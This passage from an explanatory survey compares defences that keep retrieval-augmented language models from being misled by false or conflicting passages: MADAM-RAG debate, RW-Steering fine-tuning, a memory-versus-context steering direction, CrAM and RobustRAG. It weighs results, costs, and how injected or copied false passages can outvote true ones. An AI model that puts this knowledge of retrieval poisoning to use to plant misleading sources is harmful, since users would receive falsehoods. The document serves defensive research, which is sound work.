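The output can contain several answers. In the Jordan example, the agents with the two correct years keep their answers. A third agent, whose document contains the false year 1998, can't defend that answer, and the aggregator leaves it out.

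RAMDocs, a dataset built to test the method, contains 500 ambiguous questions. Each question has one to three valid answers, and one to three documents support each answer. Each question also comes with up to two documents that give a false answer and up to two that are irrelevant or of low quality. The average question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

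They also used contradictory documents from FaithEval, where each question has one right answer. The table compares MADAM-RAG with an ordinary prompt containing all the documents and with Astute RAG, which groups the passages with text the model writes from memory. All figures are percentages.

| Model | RAMDocs, ordinary | RAMDocs, Astute RAG | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, ordinary | FaithEval, Astute RAG | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG |
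|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 27.3 | 37.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 38.5 | 44.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |

MADAM-RAG did best throughout, but its lead on RAMDocs was small. With Llama, it answered only nine more of the 500 questions correctly than the ordinary prompt did. The best system still failed on nearly two thirds of the questions, although the marking is strict and gives no credit to an answer that misses one of three valid names.

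The debate contributed less than the separate reading. On FaithEval, the second and third rounds added 5.3 points for Llama, about a third of its 15.8-point lead over the ordinary prompt. On RAMDocs, the share of the system's answers that were correct rose only from 67.4% to 68.6% after the first round. The aggregator also made the system more selective, so it left out slightly more of the valid answers.

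MADAM-RAG's separate agents help protect answers that few documents support. In a test without false documents, each question had two valid answers, one supported by a single document and the other by one to three. As the imbalance grew, accuracy fell by up to 8% with the ordinary prompt and by less with MADAM-RAG.

It is less clear how an agent decides that another agent's document is false. The agent has its own document, the aggregator's explanation and the model's memory, but no check on the source. Since models respond more to a text's relevance than to its credibility, an agent could defend a detailed forgery as well as another defends an accurate page.

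### Training a model to discount unsuitable text

The Rescorla-Wagner model is a theory of how animals learn to associate events. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, adapted it to describe how a language model divides its attention among conflicting texts. Let V be the probability that the model bases its answer on one kind of text. Adding another piece of that kind raises V by roughly

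ΔV = c(1 − V)

where c is a constant for a given number of passages. (The paper's derivation divides by a term where the algebra calls for multiplication, but this affects only the size of c.) If c is 0.3, the first false passage raises V from 0 to 0.30, the second to 0.51 and the third to about 0.66. The first does the most harm. In their tests, response quality fell by 23% for GPT-4o when one of about twenty passages was fake news.

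Their remedy, RW-Steering, fine-tunes the model rather than editing its activations. They label passages as appropriate or inappropriate, with inappropriate covering fake news, false facts, hate speech and private data. Given a question and its passages, the model learns to write an assessment of which passages to trust and then the answer. Additional training examples contain at most three inappropriate passages, in different positions, to teach the model to ignore the few that its assessment might miss.

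Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2 1.5B, a very small model. They compared it with a filter that has the model label each passage and then removes the ones the model rejects. The table gives response quality out of 100, which is the average of one score for agreement with a reference answer and another for avoiding inappropriate content.

| Share of inappropriate passages | No defence | Filter | RW-Steering |
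|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1 | 74.9 | 77.6 |
| 5% | 61.9 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 57.1 | 59.9 | 76.1 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 61.2 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 47.8 | 55.5 | 76.2 |

The filter worked well with one bad passage in twenty but did little with four. RW-Steering kept the score almost constant, even when only one passage in twenty was appropriate. This is less impressive than it would be if the bad passages were all plausible falsehoods, because a model can recognise hate speech or private records from the text alone, without knowing whether their claims are true.

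The scores also depend on GPT-4o as the judge. Wang and colleagues had people re-mark 100 samples from Gemma 2 2B and concluded that the human marks generally agreed with GPT-4o's. For freedom from inappropriate content, GPT-4o gave the filter 58.1 and RW-Steering 85.5, a difference of 27.4 points. The human marks were 73.2 and 80.0, a difference of only 6.8. RW-Steering still scored higher, but GPT-4o's marks probably exaggerate its advantage.

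Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as RW-Steering when the share of inappropriate passages was fixed. RW-Steering's advantage was that it kept working when the share changed, as it would in real searches. Wang and colleagues didn't test RW-Steering on models larger than about 3 billion parameters.

### A direction between memory and context

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, control a model's choice between memory and passage by changing its activations. They use questions that the model answers correctly alone but incorrectly after reading a false passage. For each one, they record the activations at the last token of the prompt with and without the passage. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

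v = μ_without − μ_with

They compute v at the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions. When a new prompt arrives, they add a multiple of v to the last token's activations h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α moves the model towards its memory, and a negative α moves it towards the passage. The size of α controls how far the model moves.

On Natural Questions with swapped answers, the positive setting raised the share of replies that gave only the remembered answer from 33.7% to 56.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 32.8% to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B. The negative setting raised the share that gave only the passage's answer from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama and from 52.6% to 65.4% for Gemma. The same direction also worked on other datasets, though the effect was sometimes small. On CounterFact, for example, the positive setting raised Llama's share of remembered answers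 from 35.7% to 38.9%.

When Lou and colleagues increased the contextual evidence eightfold, the share of answers Llama gave from memory fell from 56.8% to 47.9% with steering towards memory, and from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering. Steering can also reduce accuracy when no passage conflicts with the model's memory. On MacNoise questions that Llama answered correctly without a conflicting passage, accuracy fell from 100% to 80.8% with the positive setting and to 86.7% with the negative setting.

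The direction doesn't indicate whether the model should trust the passage. The right α is positive in the Super Bowl case and negative in the Twitter case, but the disagreement between passage and memory doesn't show which case applies. Lou and colleagues choose α for each direction in advance, using a validation set.

In the retrieval tests, the negative setting raised Llama's score on RGB from 62.0% to 82.0%. But the RGB passages in this test are deliberately false, and a higher score means the model followed them more often, so the 20-point gain is a loss for a user who wants the truth. On CRAG, which has ordinary retrieved passages, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%. A credibility rating or a vote could set α separately for each question, but the answers would then be only as reliable as that rating or vote.

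### Calls, lost truths and false majorities

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need and in what they sacrifice. The table shows the number of model calls for one question with ten passages, excluding training and set-up.

| Method | Model calls | True information it may lose | When most passages are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrAM | 1, plus 10 to score the passages | Any true passage with a low score | Depends on the scores |
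| RobustRAG, keyword version | 11 | Minority answers and facts spread across passages | The guarantee fails |
| MADAM-RAG | About 22 to 33 | Some valid answers that the aggregator omits | Accuracy drops |
| RW-Steering | 1, with a longer reply | Any true passage the model misjudges | Quality held steady on its own test set |
| Steering direction | 1 | All corrections, if α favours memory | Depends on the sign of α |

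RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary prompt, less than its number of calls would suggest, because each call reads only one passage. CrAM's scoring prompt doesn't include the question, so an operator could score a fixed collection once and reuse the scores. Selecting the attention heads for Llama 3 8B takes less than 43 minutes on one graphics card. CrAM and the steering direction require access to a model's internals, whereas MADAM-RAG and the keyword version of RobustRAG need only its replies.

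Methods that compare passages struggle most when false passages outnumber true ones. One test of MADAM-RAG used 200 questions that each had two valid answers, with one document supporting each answer, and then added one to three documents that promoted the same false answer. As the false documents accumulated, accuracy fell 46% for both the ordinary prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell but stayed above both. CrAM was tested with at most three false passages against four from Wikipedia, so its tests never included a false majority.

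Most of the retrieved passages can be wrong even without an attacker. Soon after a company changes its chief executive, for example, most of the pages that a search returns may still name the old one. A vote among the passages would then reject the only current page, as would a comparison with the closed-book answer.

Copying makes false majorities more likely. Suppose each of five passages has a 20% chance of being false, and all the false ones give the same wrong answer. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three passages are false is

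10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. If all five passages repeat one original report, they are either all true or all false, and the chance of a false majority is 20%. The vote then provides no more protection than reading a single passage, even though the result is unanimous.

RobustRAG and MADAM-RAG both count copies of the same source as independent evidence. RobustRAG's guarantee still holds if there are no more than k′ copies, but a widely repeated error can easily exceed that. A system could group passages by their original source and give each group one vote. It could detect many copies by their near-identical wording, but not an article that paraphrases another without citing it. To detect those, the system would have to trace where each claim came from, which none of these methods does.
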